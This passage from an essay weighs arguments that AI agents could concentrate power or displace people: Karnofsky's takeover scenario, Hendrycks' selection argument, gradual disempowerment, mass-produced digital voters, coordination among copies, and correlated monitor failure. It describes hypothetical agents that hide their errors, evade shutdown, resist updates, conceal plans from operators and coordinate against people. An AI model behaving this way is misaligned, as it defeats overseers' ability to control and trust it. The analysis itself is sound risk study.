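People who expect concentration think that having a lead will start to make it easier to extend. A developer with the best agents can build the next model sooner, earn more and buy more chips. It can also keep that model to itself, so that customers and imitators always work with an older one. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Altman considers the two great dangers of AI to be loss of human control and the concentration of power in one company or country.

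The argument that the advantages of AI agents will be widely shared is that new abilities have quickly become available to others. Thousands of firms can rent nearly the best model, and anyone with enough chips can run one that was close to the best a few months ago. OpenAI writes that it wants a market in which many companies succeed, although it has reason to say so.

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models do not yet support either side. The lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, but Epoch's two ways of measuring it differ by more than that. A lag on private tests that kept growing while progress accelerated would be good evidence of concentration, as would developers using new models internally for longer before releasing them to customers.

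Competition among many owners of capable agents should keep the price of the agents' work close to the cost of compute, even for the hardest tasks. If the price of those tasks stays near what people charge for them while compute gets cheaper, a few owners are probably keeping the difference.

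## Competition between agents and people

When firms and states compete over agents, people still decide what each side does. Some writers argue that copying and speed could end this. In their scenarios, agents become numerous enough to seize power, competition spreads agents that put their own survival first, or governments and companies stop needing people. None of this has happened, so the case for each scenario depends on its premises and on how current agents behave.

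### Enough agents to overpower people

Karnofsky's argument from his estimate of several hundred million copies has three premises:

1. Once an AI system can do nearly all the work that a person can do remotely, its owner can run a huge number of copies, and their earnings can pay for more.
2. The copies can also do research and recruit human allies, which would help them obtain servers and property that nobody can easily shut down.
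3. A population with human skills, secure resources and numbers close to humanity's could overpower people if it worked together.

He concludes that such a population could win without superior intelligence if it aimed to, but he deliberately leaves open whether it would have that aim. Speed adds to the effect of numbers, since ten million agents working at ten times human speed can do as much as a hundred million at human speed, as long as they don't have to wait for anything.

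Karnofsky doubts that people would switch off the agents' servers in time. Agents might appear to work for a company while using its servers for their own plans, or have human allies rent buildings for them. Like members of a revolutionary movement, the agents could wait to attack until many of them could act at once.

Lower estimates of the number of copies only delay this scenario, since a population 18 times smaller than Karnofsky's catches up after about four doublings. Practical difficulties are a better objection. A manager who suddenly had a million new workers would have to divide the work among them and check it, and many inventions need factories, trials and official approval before they are useful. Rival governments might also sabotage the project. But agents could manage other agents, and organisations would probably have years to adapt. Fear of sabotage could even help the agents,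 if it led a government to house them in fortified sites with their own power supply.

In an article for the think tank IEET, the philosopher John Danaher examines a related premise, that AI would have a decisive advantage over people. He finds that Sotala's list of advantages makes a reasonably powerful case but doesn't show that these advantages are the right kind to lead to disaster. For example, writing software a hundred times as fast as a person would not by itself give an agent control of an army. Karnofsky would answer that agents could pay or persuade people to do what the agents can't.

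People also command agents. If 1% of 100 million agents turned against their operators, the other 99 million could help stop them. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power could work against a single rogue system, but thinks it would fail if agents on every side co-operated against people.

### Which agents selection favours

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a revolt:

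1. Natural selection acts on any population that has variation, inheritance and differences in how fast its members spread.
2. AI agents will meet these conditions, and competition between companies and between militaries will make selection a strong influence on them.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others.
4. The most influential agents will therefore probably be selfish, and people could lose control of them.

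"Selfish" here describes an effect and implies no intention. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

Exact copying provides inheritance but no variation, which comes from developers who build different models and users who adapt them. Inheritance can also happen without exact copying, because developers reuse designs and training data from one model to the next. Agents spread at different rates because customers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more and attract imitators. An agent that is hard to switch off is also more likely to remain in use.

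The blog Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complains that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists would use a model. A very simple one has two kinds of agent, A and B, whose numbers grow each month by factors w_A and w_B:

ratio of B to A after n months = starting ratio × (w_B / w_A)^n

Suppose A agents admit their mistakes, while B agents hide them and so look more reliable. If B starts at 1% of the population and grows 20% a month relative to A, it makes up about half after 25 months. But B's share shrinks if customers also discover and drop more than one in six B agents every month. If they drop a fifth, for example, B's monthly growth factor relative to A's (w_B / w_A) falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and B slowly dies out.

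The result depends on who selects. Customers and developers select on what they can observe, which can favour flattery and concealed errors as well as real usefulness. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks by two philosophers, accepts that natural selection can work in any medium. It compares AI development to domestication, in which breeders with foresight can select for obedience. Dogs met all three conditions for natural selection, and people mostly chose dogs that were useful and didn't bite.

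Hendrycks replies that people who are competing with each other may not select AI agents carefully. A company under pressure may prefer an agent that sometimes breaks rules to one that loses sales. Holding companies liable for the damage their agents cause can change that preference, and therefore change which agents spread.

If agents replicated without permission, nobody would be choosing them for usefulness. The variants that copied themselves fastest and avoided removal would become more common, whatever else they did. Hendrycks's argument fits such a population much better than commercial products. The argument would still require a source of variation, such as agents that modify their own instructions or retrain their weights.

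### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control while every agent does as its operator asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give an argument for this that runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and co-operation.
2. Agents will replace people in many of these roles, because organisations that refuse to use them will lose to those that do.
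3. As institutions depend less on people, people have less power to influence them.
4. Institutions influence one another, so a loss of human influence over one can spread to the rest.
5. People could therefore lose their influence gradually and permanently, without any agent planning to take it.

About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn money by working and spend it. If that income went to the owners of agents instead, or to the agents' own operations, companies would have less reason to produce what everyone else needs.

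Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A government that taxed agents' profits and used automated police could ignore its citizens at less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and so needs less from its population.

Cheap copying of agents speeds up automation, and the mere expectation of automation may discourage people from training and firms from paying for that training. Fewer people would then have the skills, which would make automation more necessary.

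A government could tax the owners of agents and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people rich, but point out that it would make them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. The example of Norway suggests that this need not end badly, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

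Citizens could also use agents, for example to read complicated laws, expose corruption or organise a campaign. This would protect their influence if they could afford agents nearly as good as those of governments and large companies. It would help less if the police could use agents to predict and prevent every effective protest.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while governments still needed human soldiers and engineers, they would keep their bargaining power. The objection is fair, but disempowerment could do a lot of harm before it stopped, because people who had already lost their jobs would not regain their influence just because the soldiers and engineers kept theirs.

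### Rules that count heads

Copying causes a different problem if AI systems ever gain rights. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds whose interests matter morally. Many laws treat people equally by counting each person the same, which works partly because human populations grow slowly, but digital minds that can copy themselves could multiply quickly.

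Suppose a country pays each of its 100 million people $1,000 a month, then extends the payment to 100,000 digital minds without increasing the budget. If the number of digital minds doubles every month, it matches the number of people after about ten months, and the payment falls to about $500. Two months later it is below $200. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a person could not. Paying according to need might not help people either, because the same money could keep many more digital minds than people alive.

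*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of voters.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss several remedies:

- Anyone who creates a digital mind could have to deposit enough money to support it.
- The state could issue a limited number of permits for new minds.
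- A mind that copies itself could have to share its vote with the copies, so that a creator and 999 copies would have one vote between them.

One way to test whether limits on agents' copying are fair is to ask whether people would accept the same limits for themselves. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably limit human reproduction too. Rules that favour people over digital minds with equal moral status and greater needs are harder to defend, because they could resemble past discrimination between groups of people. Designing new minds to accept human privileges might avoid conflict, but their consent would be less convincing because someone had engineered it.

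The remedies also need enforcement. To divide votes among copies, officials would have to know which minds came from the same original, and an owner could disguise copies by retraining them slightly. Today's agents have no votes or welfare rights, and people dispute whether any are conscious. Even so, a person could already use them to distort a count, for example by signing an online petition under thousands of invented names.

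### Whether copies act as one side

Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies acting together, and mass-produced voters are a threat only if they vote alike. The arguments from Hendrycks and from Kulveit's group don't depend on coordination, since agents that compete with one another could still displace people. But some people own the agents and gain from their work, so it is misleading to treat agents and people as opposing sides.

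Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, treats copies of a model as a unit. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best models. He described the result as "basically 10 minds" that would decide almost everything.

Copies of an AI agent may cooperate if their goals don't refer to themselves. Philosophers call a goal indexical if its meaning depends on who has it, as "keep me running" does. Two copies with that goal may fight over the last available chip, because each wants it for itself. If their goal is "cure malaria" instead, one might shut down to let the other finish. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI with non-indexical goals produces a population with identical motives. Threatening to punish individual copies would not deter such a population if the copies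 were willing to sacrifice themselves.

But present agents get many of their goals from their instructions. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate, one instance tries to lower the price while the other tries to raise it. The writers and reviewers in the port of Bun had the same weights but opposing jobs. Danaher also doubts that co-operation between AIs would be perfect, because some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine.

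Experiments suggest that copies of a model don't always co-operate well, even though their weights are identical. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had instances of one model play a game in which the receiver of a gift gains more than the giver loses. Everyone gains if all give, but each player is tempted to keep its own resources. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to co-operate much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, and results also varied between groups of the same model. These models are old, and newer ones may co-operate more.

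The attack on Hugging Face is more recent evidence that large numbers of agents can co-operate without permission. But the attackers had similar assignments and faced the same obstacle, and hundreds of other agents on the message board did not join them. The attack is therefore weak evidence about what instances would do if they worked for rival companies.

Training could still give every instance of a model a tendency that different instructions don't remove. For example, if a model had learned to avoid being replaced, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent might disagree about the price but both resist an update. They could do this without communicating, because each would respond to the same situation with the same weights.

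This possibility also weakens the argument that people can defend themselves with agents of their own. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Two monitors with independent errors would together miss 1%, but two copies that overlook the same actions would still miss 10%. An operator can reduce this risk by using a different model as the second monitor, adding simple software checks, and keeping a shutdown control that no agent can change.

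### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view that agents are a rival population. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

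Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power. An agent may be excellent at planning, but it can't move money unless someone gives it access to an account. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and this control doesn't require a person to read every output. For example, a bank could limit how much an agent may spend, record its actions, and automatically stop it when it does something unusual. Businesses have a commercial reason to keep control, since an agent that often ignores its instructions is a poor product.

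The evidence on software supports part of this view, since releases rose far less than coding activity after developers adopted AI. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, people stopped reviewing many of the changes, so organisations can evidently give up some control long before agents transform the economy.

Slow adoption is a better answer to Karnofsky's argument than to that of Kulveit and colleagues. It would give governments time to prepare for an attack, but people could still lose influence gradually, through steps that might each look reasonable to those who took them. To detect such a loss early, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.
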